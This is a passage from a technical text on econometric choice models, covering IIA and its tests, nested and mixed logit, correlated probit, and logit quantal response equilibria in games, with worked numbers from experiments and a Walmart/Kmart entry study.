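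That may be reasonable for an unrelated option, but a fourth option that copies option 2 should take its entire share from option 2. The standard illustration is a city where the car and a blue bus take equally long and each has half the commuters. The operator then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. The logit now has three equal utilities, so the car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Bierlaire notes in *Nested logit* that painting the buses two colors raises public transport from 50% to 66% of trips. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works the example for any starting odds r of car against bus, and the car's share falls from r/(r + 1) to r/(r + 2). If 80% of people drive at first, r is 4, and adding the red bus lowers the car's share to 67%.

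The duplicate also raises the log-sum, by

σ log((W + w_new)/W) = −σ log(1 − s)

For the second bus this is 0.41σ. With the σ of $6 calculated earlier from a bus fare elasticity, commuters would gain an average of $2.43 a trip from the paint, which is absurd. The gain arises because the model gives the red bus its own independent shock, but the two buses share nearly everything the analyst did not measure, including comfort and convenience.

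Betancourt adds that drawing riders from cars could be the right prediction if the extra bus shortened waits or opened up more seats. IIA is also convenient because an analyst who knows the odds between options in the full list can work out the probabilities for any shorter list without refitting the model, and can combine data from people who faced different lists.

### Testing for IIA

If IIA holds, deleting an option should leave the coefficients unchanged apart from sampling error. McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, turned this prediction into the test that most applied work uses.

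1. Fit the logit to all the options. Call the estimates b_full and their covariance matrix V_full.
2. Delete one or more options, together with everyone who chose them, and fit the logit again to get b_short and V_short.
3. Keep only the coefficients that both fits can estimate. The constant of a deleted option drops out, for example.
4. Compute H = (b_short − b_full)′ (V_short − V_full)⁻¹ (b_short − b_full).
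5. Compare H with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients kept. A large H is evidence against the logit.

When the logit is true, the full fit is efficient, so the variance of the difference between the two estimates is V_short − V_full. The variances would add if the estimates came from independent data, but here the data overlap. Suppose the coefficient on travel time is −0.050 with a standard error of 0.008 in the full fit, and −0.068 with a standard error of 0.010 in the fit without the bus. The difference is 0.018 and its standard error is √(0.010² − 0.008²) = 0.006, so H = (0.018/0.006)² = 9. The 5% threshold for one coefficient is 3.84, so the test rejects the logit.

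In a real sample, the estimated V_short − V_full may not be positive semidefinite, as a covariance matrix must be, so H can be negative even though a chi-squared variable cannot. *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Fry and Harris, 1993) reports that McFadden and Hausman suggested treating a negative value as support for IIA. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) attributes negative values to an improper variance matrix and warns that positive values can mislead for the same reason. With the right variance matrix, the statistic is close to chi-squared even in small samples.

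Simulations of the test as it is normally run are discouraging. Fry and Harris generated choices among three options from a true logit model, with 250 to 1,000 people in each sample. The rate of false rejections was erratic and tended to be too high, especially when they deleted the least popular option. Fok and Paap repeated the simulation with four options, using 10,000 simulated datasets for each sample size. They also generated data from models that violate IIA to measure how often the test detected the violation.

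Fok and Paap compare it with their own test, which uses the fact that if the logit is true, choices among people who picked either of two given options follow a two-option logit. Four options make six pairs, which give more conditions than there are coefficients, and the test checks whether one set of coefficients can satisfy all the conditions. The table gives rejection rates at the 5% level. For the nested and mixed logit, both explained below, Fok and Paap first adjusted the thresholds so that each test would reject a true logit 5% of the time.

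| Choices in the sample | Deletion test: true logit | Deletion test: nested logit | Deletion test: mixed logit | Pairs test: true logit | Pairs test: nested logit | Pairs test: mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 10% | 5% | 4% | 64% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 25% | 7% | 5% | 80% | 16% |
| 4,000 | 11% | 69% | 24% | 5% | 94% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 81% | 49% | 5% | 97% | 66% |

With 400 choices, the deletion test rejects a true logit three times as often as it should, and once this is corrected, it rejects a mixed logit no more often than a true one. The pairs test is clearly better but would still miss most mixed logits in a sample of 1,000. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, found that false rejections depend on how the explanatory variables are distributed, which an analyst cannot easily correct for. They judged tests that use a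 shortened list of options unsatisfactory for applied work. Passing a test in a sample of a few hundred is therefore very weak evidence for IIA, and failing one is only slightly stronger evidence against it.

Instead of deleting options, the analyst can fit a more general model that contains the logit as a special case and test whether it fits significantly better. McFadden and Hausman also proposed this test, with the nested logit as the general model. The test tends to work well if the violation has the form the analyst had in mind. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* derives another check, which compares two measures of the curvature of the log-likelihood. The two should agree on average if the model is right, and a gap can indicate that coefficients differ between people.

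### Similar options and decoys in experiments

Experimenters can change the list of options directly. In *Similarity between Stimuli*, David Rumelhart and James Greeno (1971) asked students which of two celebrities they would rather spend an hour talking to. The students judged all 36 pairs formed from three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. Luce's formula gives each celebrity a single weight w_i, so the odds between two politicians follow from the odds of each against the same athlete. The formula fitted poorly, and a model in which celebrities in the same profession share features fitted better. Someone choosing between two politicians can ignore how they feel about politicians in general, so smaller differences decide the choice.

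In *Elimination by Aspects*, Amos Tversky (1972) compared choices from pairs with choices from three options, two of which were alike. With gambles and college applicants, adding an option reduced choices of the similar option by more than constant odds allow. When people judged which of several squares contained the most dots, the odds stayed roughly constant. IIA may therefore hold well for some tasks even though it fails for others.

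Decoys cause the model to fail in a different way. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto (1982) offered people two products, one cheaper and one of higher quality, and then added a third that was clearly worse than one of them but not the other. Although hardly anyone wants such an option, adding it tended to raise the share of people who chose the product that was clearly better than it.

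In *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When another group could also choose a plainly inferior pen, 46% took the elegant pen and 2% took the inferior one. Under IIA, the elegant pen's share would have fallen to 35%. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the ten-point rise could be chance.

In an example from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008), 100 students chose between subscriptions to The Economist. Offered the website for $59 or print and website together for $125, 32 chose the more expensive combination. When a third option was added, print alone for $125, nobody took it, but 84 chose the combination. These choices were hypothetical, and a reader who sees print alone priced at $125 might infer that print is worth a lot. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014),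 in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that decoy effects mostly depend on describing products by numbers, and largely disappear when people see pictures or try the products themselves. Decoys are therefore a real problem for a model of choices from a comparison table, but probably a smaller one for a model of commuting.

Some other random utility model can explain the similarity results. It only has to let similar options share part of their shocks. No random utility model can explain a decoy that raises another option's share. Suppose each person's utilities stay the same when the list grows. Anyone who finds option i best in the longer list must also find it best in the shorter one, so the longer list cannot have more such people. The argument works for every joint distribution of the shocks, correlated or not, and the property is called regularity. (Rationally inattentive people can violate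 it, as the earlier example of the bus and the train showed.)

Regularity is the simplest of a family of such restrictions, which Block and Marschak worked out in 1960. Write P(1 | 12) for the probability of choosing option 1 from options 1 and 2. Then any random utility model requires

P(1 | 12) − P(1 | 123) − P(1 | 124) + P(1 | 1234) ≥ 0

because the left side is the probability that option 1 beats option 2 but loses to both 3 and 4. An experimenter who has choices from enough different lists can check these inequalities without assuming anything about the shape of the shocks. A modeler could always escape them by letting v_i depend on what else is on offer, but without a rule for how it depends, the model would predict nothing about a new list.

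### Nested logit

The simplest fix is to sort the options into groups, called nests, and let the options in a nest share part of their shock. The utility of option i in nest m is v_i plus a term common to the nest plus an independent Gumbel shock with scale σ_m. The common term is distributed so that the sum of the two random terms is Gumbel with scale σ, which requires σ_m ≤ σ. The total shocks of two options in the same nest have correlation 1 − (σ_m/σ)², and shocks in different nests are independent.

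The common term cancels from any comparison within a nest, leaving a logit with the smaller scale:

P(i | m) = exp(v_i/σ_m) / Σ_{j in m} exp(v_j/σ_m)

By max-stability, the best option in the nest is equivalent to a single option whose systematic utility is the nest's own log-sum:

L_m = σ_m log Σ_{j in m} exp(v_j/σ_m)

Adding the common term back makes the shock of this composite option Gumbel with scale σ, so the choice among nests is a logit as well:

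P(m) = exp(L_m/σ) / Σ_k exp(L_k/σ)

The probability of option i is P(i | m) · P(m). When σ_m = σ for every nest, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit.

Now put the two buses in one nest with scale σ_b and leave the car on its own. If all three have systematic utility v, the buses' log-sum is v + σ_b log 2, and

P(car) = 1/(1 + 2^(σ_b/σ))

| σ_b/σ | Correlation of the buses' shocks | Car's share | Rise in the log-sum from the second bus |
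|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 0.41σ |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 37% | 0.29σ |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41% | 0.19σ |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 46% | 0.09σ |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | 50% | 0 |

The correlation between the two buses' shocks has to be very high before the model treats the buses as one option. Even at 0.75, which most people would call strong, adding a second bus that differs only in color lowers the car's predicted share by nearly nine percentage points.

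Bierlaire fits the model to 2,544 choices among a non-stop flight, a one-stop flight on a single airline and a one-stop flight with a change of airline. Putting the two one-stop flights in a nest gives σ_m/σ = 0.55 and a correlation of 0.70 between their shocks. The log-likelihood improves from −1635.1 to −1613.9. Twice the difference is 42, far above the 3.84 needed to reject the ordinary logit at the 5% level with one extra parameter.

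Fitting a nested logit takes little extra computation, but its log-likelihood is generally not concave, so the computer may stop at a peak that is not the highest. Fitting the choice within nests first and then the choice among them avoids this problem. It requires only two ordinary logits, but it does not use all the information in the data. In the flight data, the estimated constant for non-stop flights is 4.90 when the model is fitted in steps and 1.74 when it is fitted jointly.

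The larger drawback is that the analyst must choose the nests beforehand. Each option belongs to exactly one nest, and IIA still holds within each nest. Driving to a BART station resembles both driving and other ways of using BART, but a tree can represent only one of these similarities. To estimate σ_m, the analyst also needs data in which the attributes or the lists of options vary enough to show which options people switch to when one gets worse.

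### Mixed logit

Similar options may also compete because the same people like them. The mixed logit keeps independent Gumbel shocks but lets β differ from person to person with some density f(β):

P_i = ∫ [exp(βx_i/σ) / Σ_j exp(βx_j/σ)] f(β) dβ

Each person's choice probabilities satisfy IIA, but the population's shares do not. Suppose the systematic utility of any bus is 3σ above the car's for half of all commuters and 3σ below it for the other half. With one bus, the car's share is 50%. With two identical buses, the first half drives 2.4% of the time and the second half 90.9%, so the car's share falls only to 46.7%, because few people were close to indifferent.

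The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever people differ in measured ways, as they did in the BART sample. If population shares satisfied IIA, deleting the walk to BART would have raised the predicted share of driving alone from 53.2% to 57.5%. Train's model, a plain logit for each person, predicted 55.8%, because the people for whom walking to BART looked good also tended to have other good options. An analyst who adds relevant personal characteristics to a logit may therefore not need to change the model further.

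McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000) that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Adding independent Gumbel shocks with a small scale σ to the true random utilities U_i makes the choice a logit given the U_i. As σ shrinks, the probability of choosing the option with the highest U_i approaches one, so averaging over the distribution of the U_i gives nearly the true choice probabilities. The last step is to approximate the U_i using random coefficients on functions of the attributes.

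The theorem promises that some set of functions and some density f will do. It doesn't say that the usual specification, with independent normal coefficients on a few raw attributes, comes anywhere near. Take three options with x = 0, 1 and 2 and utility βx. Whatever β is, the logit gives the middle option a probability of

1/(exp(−β/σ) + 1 + exp(β/σ))

which is at most 1/3. No distribution of β can raise the average above 1/3, so this mixed logit fails badly if most people like the middle option best. A term in x² or a constant for each option would solve the problem. Nor can a mixed logit reproduce decoy effects that violate regularity, since it is a random utility model itself.

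The integral has no closed form, so a computer approximates it by drawing many values of β from f, calculating the logit probability for each and averaging the probabilities. It repeats this for every person at every step of the search. The log-likelihood can have several peaks, and too few draws bias the estimates. The data often limit estimation more than the computation does. With one choice per person from an unchanging list, it is hard to tell how much people differ, because a wide spread of tastes and a large σ both make choices look noisy. Observing several choices by each person helps a great deal. The model then multiplies the probabilities of that person's choices before averaging over β, so a person's tastes, such as a commuter's dislike of buses, stay the same across choices.

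### Correlated probit and current practice

Another approach replaces the Gumbel distribution with a joint normal distribution that allows any pattern of correlation among the shocks. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, applied it to commuters' choices among three ways to travel to the center of Washington, D.C. The predictions differed substantially from those of the logit. The earlier comparison found almost no difference between logit and probit, but it used independent normal shocks, so the correlation among the shocks matters far more than the shape of their distribution.

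Each probability in this model is an integral over J − 1 dimensions. Wise and Hausman thought four or five options quite feasible, and simulation has since made it possible to handle more, though slowly. The number of free parameters in an unrestricted covariance matrix also grows quickly. After normalization it is J(J − 1)/2 − 1, or 2 for three options, 20 for the seven in the BART study and 44 for ten. Forecasting a new option is harder still, because there are no past choices from which to estimate how its shock is correlated with the others. Wise and Hausman reduce this problem by attributing part of the correlation to differences in how people value measured attributes, since a new option's attributes can also be measured.

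Correlated shocks also make market shares harder to interpret. When shocks are independent and identically distributed, whatever their shape, the option with the larger share has the larger systematic utility. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, notes that this holds as long as the shocks are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options doesn't change their joint distribution. Without exchangeability, there is generally no rule for ranking options by their shares that works for every shock distribution. For example, if the two buses' shocks are almost perfectly correlated, each bus gets about a quarter of commuters and the car gets half, though all three have the same systematic utility.

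With modern data, computing time is often the limit. Schmidt (2026), in *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation*, models supermarket purchases across many product categories, comparing a mixed logit with a factorization model, which describes each shopper and each product by a short list of numbers learned from the data. The factorization model predicted better as the number of categories grew, because a shopper's purchases in one category help predict their purchases in another. The mixed logit did not improve in this way.

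She also compares two ways of estimating such models. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long sequence of parameter values whose distribution approaches the one implied by the data. Variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the closest match. Markov chain Monte Carlo gave the most accurate predictions in simulations but was too slow for the full supermarket data. Variational inference was much faster and only slightly less accurate, and on the supermarket data it beat the mixed logit in both accuracy and running time. Better predictions for existing products do not guarantee better predictions for a new one, because the analyst still has to guess how it relates to the others, much as Train did when he gave BART the constants of a bus.

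## Using logit best responses in games

In a game, the systematic utility of an action depends on what other people do. A goalkeeper gains more from diving left if the kicker often shoots left, and the kicker's best shot depends in turn on the goalkeeper's habits. To use the logit here, replace v_i with the player's expected payoff from action i, given the probabilities with which the other players act. For player n this gives the logit best response

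P_ni = exp(v_ni(P_−n)/σ) / Σ_j exp(v_nj(P_−n)/σ)

where P_−n stands for the choice probabilities of everyone except n. Each player's probabilities now appear in the other players' formulas. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium as a set of probabilities that satisfies all the formulas at once. If everyone expects these probabilities and responds to them, the same probabilities come out.

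The shocks can again be tastes or mistakes. Players know their own shocks but not those of the others, so they respond to the probabilities of the others' moves, not the moves themselves. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that if the shocks are also independent across players and everyone knows the payoffs and the shock distributions, the equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is optimal given what that player knows and the others' plans.

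Every finite game has a logit equilibrium. The logit formulas continuously map each set of choice probabilities for the players to another such set. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one set maps to itself, and it is therefore an equilibrium.

### Matching pennies with unequal payoffs

Two players choose at the same time. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. The table gives their payoffs in cents, with Row's first.

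| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Let q be the probability of Top and p the probability of Left. Row's expected gain from choosing Top instead of Bottom is

[320p + 40(1 − p)] − [40p + 80(1 − p)] = 320p − 40

and the same calculation gives Column a gain of 40 − 80q from choosing Left instead of Right. The logit equilibrium solves

q = 1/(1 + exp(−(320p − 40)/σ))

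p = 1/(1 + exp(−(40 − 80q)/σ))

These equations have no closed-form solution, but one can guess p, compute q, use q to update p, and repeat. Starting from p = 50%, this gives the following.

| Round | Top, σ = 40 | Left, σ = 40 | Top, σ = 10 | Left, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 29% | 100% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 36% | 3% | 98% |
| 3 | 87% | 32% | 100% | 2% |
| 4 | 83% | 34% | 3% | 98% |
| 5 | 85% | 33% | 100% | 2% |
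| Equilibrium | 84% | 33% | 71% | 15% |

With σ = 40 cents, the numbers settle down. With σ = 10 cents, they jump back and forth forever, although an equilibrium exists. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the remaining error by about

−[320q(1 − q)/σ] · [80p(1 − p)/σ]

which is −0.47 for σ = 40 and −6.8 for σ = 10. A modeler whose program fails to converge should therefore not conclude that the game has no equilibrium. Here a higher q lowers p, and a lower p lowers Row's response, so there is exactly one solution and a bisection search will find it. Moving only a tenth of the way to the new values in each round also works.

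In a Nash equilibrium, where players respond without shocks, both players must be indifferent or they would not mix. Column is indifferent when 40 − 80q = 0, so Row plays Top with probability q = 50%. Because this condition contains only Column's payoffs, raising Row's payoff of 320 to 3,200 would make Column play Left less often but would not change how often Row plays Top. The logit equilibrium has no such indifference condition, so Row's own payoffs can affect how often Row plays Top. If Row's payoff from Top and Left rises from 80 to 320 with σ = 40, the probability of Top rises from 50% to 84%.

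Top has probability 50% under both Nash play and coin flipping but a higher probability in the logit equilibrium, so the logit equilibrium is not a compromise between the two. As σ falls from a very large value, the probability of Top climbs to a maximum of about 85%, near σ = 33 cents, and then declines. At σ = 1 cent it is 52%, and Left has its Nash probability of 12.5%.

### Logit dynamics

The failed iteration assumes that everyone changes plans at once. Suppose instead that there are large populations of row and column players, and that people revise at random times, each choosing a logit best response to the current shares. As the populations grow, the shares follow the logit dynamic

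dq/dt = (logit best response to p) − q

dp/dt = (logit best response to q) − p

*On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) studies this process for many populations and actions. The shares stop moving exactly when they form a logit equilibrium.

In a game with two players and two actions each, the shares always converge to an equilibrium. Row's response does not depend on q, so the derivative of dq/dt with respect to q is −1. The derivative of dp/dt with respect to p is also −1, for the same reason. The two sum to −2 everywhere, so any region of starting points shrinks in area as it moves. The region inside a closed loop would keep the same area, so there can be no cycles, and a path in the plane that neither cycles nor leaves the square must converge to a rest point. Matching pennies has only one rest point, so every path converges to it for any σ above zero. The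 argument does not extend to larger games, and in some of them the shares cycle forever.

*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) uses the instability of the simultaneous updates to choose σ. Players start with a very large σ and gradually become more precise until the repeated responses stop being stable. In the matching pennies game, that happens at about σ = 26 cents, where Top has probability 84% and Left 26%. *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* (2013) compares a similar stability requirement with experimental data on ten two-by-two games. In two of the games, average play was closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the stable logit equilibrium.

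### Small σ and several equilibria

Suppose a sequence of logit equilibria converges as σ falls to zero. If an action's expected payoff stays below the best one by some fixed amount, its probability goes to zero, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

Not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) analyzes a game in which three players each choose one of two sides and a player wins by being alone. If the first two players take opposite sides, the third cannot win and is indifferent, so any mixture by the third player gives a Nash equilibrium. Of the equilibria in which the third player chooses both sides with positive probability, logit equilibria approach only the one with equal probabilities, because the third player's remaining payoff difference vanishes much faster than σ.

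*Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) proves that, as σ shrinks, the set of pairs of a game and one of its logit equilibria uniformly approximates the set of pairs of a game and one of its Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium that no logit equilibria of the same game approach is therefore still close, when σ is small, to a logit equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs.

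When σ is large, responses are too flat for more than one equilibrium. Several can appear as σ falls, especially when players want to match each other. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If the other player chooses A with probability p, the gain from choosing A is 2p − (1 − p), so an equilibrium satisfies

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(3p − 1)/σ))

With σ = 1, the only solution is about 80%. When σ is below 0.32, there are three solutions, which at σ = 0.3 are 6%, 19% and 99.9%. A modeler who reports only the first solution the computer finds could miss the others.

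McKelvey and Palfrey prove that in almost all games, starting at the even mixture at infinite σ and following the connected path of logit equilibria as σ falls to zero selects a single Nash equilibrium. In this example, the path leads to both players choosing A. The rule is convenient, but its result is not evidence about which equilibrium a particular group will play, since people who have always chosen B have no reason to start from an even mixture.

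The path can also bend, so that a game has several logit equilibria at intermediate values of σ. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) finds that this happens even in some games with a single Nash equilibrium, including prisoner's dilemmas. In games with many successive moves, the number of complete plans grows exponentially, so following the path takes a lot of computation. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by using the probabilities of sequences of moves instead of complete plans.

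### How people play matching pennies

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia play the game above once for money, along with two versions that differ only in Row's payoff from Top and Left. Each version had 25 players in each role. The table compares their choices with the predictions, giving the share of Top and then the share of Left.

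| Row's payoff from Top and Left | Nash | Logit, σ = 40 | Logit, σ = 10 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
| 320 | 50%, 12.5% | 84%, 33% | 71%, 15% | 96%, 16% |
| 44 | 50%, 91% | 40%, 55% | 35%, 77% | 8%, 80% |

The Nash prediction for Row is right only when the payoffs are symmetric. In the other versions, Row players moved strongly toward the action whose payoff had become relatively attractive. The logit equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of this shift but not its size. If both players have the same σ, the predicted probability of Top cannot rise above 85% in the second version or fall below 35% in the third.

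Estimating σ by maximum likelihood requires solving for the equilibrium at each candidate value. In the second version, where 24 of 25 chose Top and 4 of 25 chose Left, the estimate is about 24 cents, with predicted shares of 83% for Top and 24% for Left. Giving each role its own σ fits the observed shares exactly. Top is worth 11.2 cents more than Bottom when 16% choose Left, so Row's σ would be 11.2/log(0.96/0.04), or 3.5 cents. The same calculation gives a σ of 22 cents for Column.

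Row players probably did not foresee how Column would react. That is more plausible than students in one role being six times as precise as students in the other. Someone who expects Column to choose evenly thinks that Top is worth 120 cents more, not 11. The equilibrium assumes correct beliefs, but people who play a game only once can't learn what to expect. Goeree and Holt report that the effect of Row's own payoff was less dramatic when people played ten rounds, but persisted. In an earlier experiment by Jack Ochs, Row players still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

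McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the scale by maximum likelihood for various experiments. *Doing statistical game theory*, a notebook for the game theory software Gambit, reworks examples from their paper, beginning with Ochs's data. A tougher test is to use σ from one game to predict play in another. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey apply σ = 2.5 to two experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which people met a new partner each round.

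The first experiment was a prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 8 each if both cooperated and 3.5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other earned nothing. In the later rounds, 20 to 25% cooperated, which corresponds to a σ between 2.3 and 2.8. In the other experiment, a player who insisted earned 6 if the partner gave way, and the partner earned 2. Both earned nothing if they made the same choice. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, players give way 25% of the time. In the logit equilibrium with σ = 2.5, they give way 39% of the time, which is closer to the 37% that Cooper and colleagues observed.

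This agreement may be partly luck. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a scale estimated in one experiment to predict behavior in another with different subjects and payments. Haile and colleagues report that most papers estimate a new scale for each treatment. They also report that a formal test on auction data rejected the assumption that the distribution of shocks is fixed, and that the best-fitting distribution changes as players gain experience.

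### Whether the equilibrium can fit anything

Haile and colleagues asked how much evidence a good fit provides. They proved that in any finite game, any behavior that gives every action a positive probability is a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of mean-zero shocks. This remains true if the shocks must be independent across actions but can have different distributions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action but can be correlated.

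Goeree, Holt and Palfrey illustrate this in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) with a choice between payoffs of 1 and 2. Suppose people choose the worse option 90% of the time. Shocks that average zero can produce this result if the better option has no shock and the worse one has a shock of 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The worse option then totals 3 in 90% of cases, which is more than the better option's 2.

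For a version with identical distributions, draw the better option's shock uniformly between 0 and 20. Let the worse option's shock be the same number plus 2, and subtract 20 if the result exceeds 20. Each shock is then uniform between 0 and 20, but the worse option's shock is larger by 2 with probability 0.9. (Subtracting 10 from both makes their means zero.)

These shocks are of interest only because they show that the equilibrium condition by itself rules out almost nothing, so any success in fitting one game must come from the added assumptions about the shocks. Assuming independent and identically distributed shocks does impose limits, but their tightness depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, one can fit any cooperation rate below 50% by choosing σ.

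Goeree and colleagues replied by dropping the shocks and placing conditions directly on how players respond to expected payoffs. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has a positive probability, and probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. An action becomes more likely when its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same (responsiveness), and actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones (monotonicity). The logit satisfies all these conditions.

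In the matching pennies game with a payoff of 320, monotonicity requires the probability of Top to be above 50% if that of Left is above 12.5%, and the probability of Left to be below 50% if that of Top is above 50%. Any regular equilibrium therefore has Top between 50% and 100% and Left between 12.5% and 50%. This region covers three sixteenths of all possible pairs of probabilities, and it contains the observed shares of 96% for Top and 16% for Left. In a similar game that Goeree and colleagues analyze, the corresponding region covers one sixth.

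They also prove the effect of a player's own payoff without a formula for the response. Suppose Row's payoff at (Top, Left) rises but Row does not choose Top more often. Column then has no reason to choose Left less often, so the expected payoff from Top rises relative to Bottom. By responsiveness, Row must then choose Top more often, which contradicts the assumption.

This proof needs Row to respond to expected payoffs in the same way before and after the change. Haile and colleagues call the corresponding condition on shocks invariance, meaning that their joint distribution does not change with the payoffs. It gives a test that works for any number of actions:

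1. Use the observed choices to compute each action's expected payoff in both versions of the game, relative to the player's average over all actions.
2. Rank the actions by how much this relative payoff rose.
3. For each k, check that the total probability of the top k actions did not fall.

With two actions, the test only requires that an action's probability not fall when its payoff advantage grows. The Goeree and Holt data pass this test. Across the three versions, Top's advantage was −4.8, −1.6 and 11.2 cents, and its share was 8%, 48% and 96%. Left's advantage was −36.8, 1.6 and 33.6 cents, and its share was 16%, 48% and 80%. So the data are consistent with some fixed response for each role, even though they reject a logit with one σ for both roles.

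Exchangeability of the shocks, the condition that came up earlier with market shares, guarantees monotonicity. Without exchangeability, quite ordinary shocks can cause trouble. Suppose three options have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and independent normal shocks with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. People choose the first option about 26% of the time, because its shock is often large, and almost never choose the second, although it pays more on average. (The working paper by Goeree and colleagues puts the first option's share at about one half, which is too high.)

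In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the objection irrelevant because nearly all applications assume independent and identically distributed shocks. This reply rebuts the claim that the logit equilibrium cannot fail, but Haile and colleagues had not made that claim. They are still right that a close fit to one game with a freely estimated σ is weak evidence for such a model, and that a fit to several games with the same σ is much stronger evidence. If the shocks are private and independent across players, the players' actions should also be statistically independent, which an experimenter can check directly.

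### When every player sees the shocks

Private shocks suit a laboratory game between strangers, but they are less suitable for two store chains that know each other's costs and have watched each other for years. Such chains know each other's shocks and only the analyst does not, so each chain responds to what the other actually does.

Suppose two firms decide whether to enter a market. Before adding Gumbel shocks with σ = 1 to both options, staying out is worth 0, entering alone is worth 0, and entering alongside the rival is worth −0.5. If the shocks are private, each firm enters with a probability p that solves p = 1/(1 + exp(0.5p)), so p is 44%. Both firms then enter 20% of the time, and in some of these cases a firm regrets entering once it sees that its rival has entered too.

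If both firms know all the shocks, the analyst can calculate the probability that a given outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would want to change its action. Both firms entering is an equilibrium if each prefers to enter when the other does. Each firm has this preference with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that both firms have it is the product, 14%.

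| Outcome | Probability with private shocks | Probability that it is an equilibrium, known shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enters | 31% | 25% |
| Only firm 1 enters | 25% | 31% |
| Only firm 2 enters | 25% | 31% |
| Both enter | 20% | 14% |

The last column adds up to 101.5% before rounding because 1.5% of cases have two equilibria. In these cases each firm would enter only if the other stayed out, and the model does not determine which equilibrium occurs.

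Koh (2026), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, uses the products as upper limits. An outcome can happen only when it is an equilibrium, so its observed frequency cannot exceed the probability that it is one. For a list of actions y = (y_1, …, y_N), one for each player, this means

frequency of y ≤ Π_n Pr(y_n is best for player n when the others choose y_−n)

and with Gumbel shocks each factor is a logit probability. The estimate is the set of all parameter values that satisfy these inequalities. Nobody has to assume how the players settle on one equilibrium when there are two.

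The method is fast because the logarithm of a logit probability is concave in the coefficients, as in ordinary maximum likelihood. A sum of such logarithms is also concave, so the permitted set is convex, and a standard optimization routine can find the lowest and highest value of each coefficient. The method does not require listing the equilibria or simulating individual shocks.

When a shock affects all the players, as strong local demand does, the simple product holds only at a given level of that shock, so Koh averages the product over the possible levels. Multiplying each firm's overall logit probabilities would be wrong, because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. The method also covers only equilibria in which nobody randomizes, so it is a poor fit for matching pennies, where small known shocks usually leave no such equilibrium.

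Koh applied the method to data on whether Walmart and Kmart had stores in 2,065 American counties. Walmart was in 48% of them and Kmart in 19%. Finding the ranges of nine payoff parameters took 112 seconds of computing time. Koh also ran a search with enough additional inequalities to capture everything the model implies. This search took 14,061 seconds, even though it covered only the region that the fast method had found.

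The fast method gives wider ranges because it limits each outcome separately. In the two-firm example, it would accept data in which each firm enters alone 31% of the time, so that exactly one firm enters 62% of the time. The full model allows at most 61%, because both outcomes are sometimes equilibria in the same market and only one of them can happen. The next table shows how much precision is lost for four of the parameters. It gives 99% confidence ranges, measured in standard deviations of the unobserved part of profit.

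| Effect on profit | Fast method | Comparison search |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's presence | −0.95 to 0.00 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| Population | 0.92 to 1.73 | 1.16 to 1.63 |
| Retail sales per person | −0.02 to 1.74 | 0.42 to 1.37 |
| Urban share of population | 0.02 to 2.44 | 0.88 to 2.07 |

The fast method cannot rule out that the chains have no effect on each other. Its upper limit on the effect is exactly zero only because Koh did not allow a rival's presence to raise profit. The search finds a negative effect, but its ranges come from sampled points and may be too narrow if it missed points near the edge.

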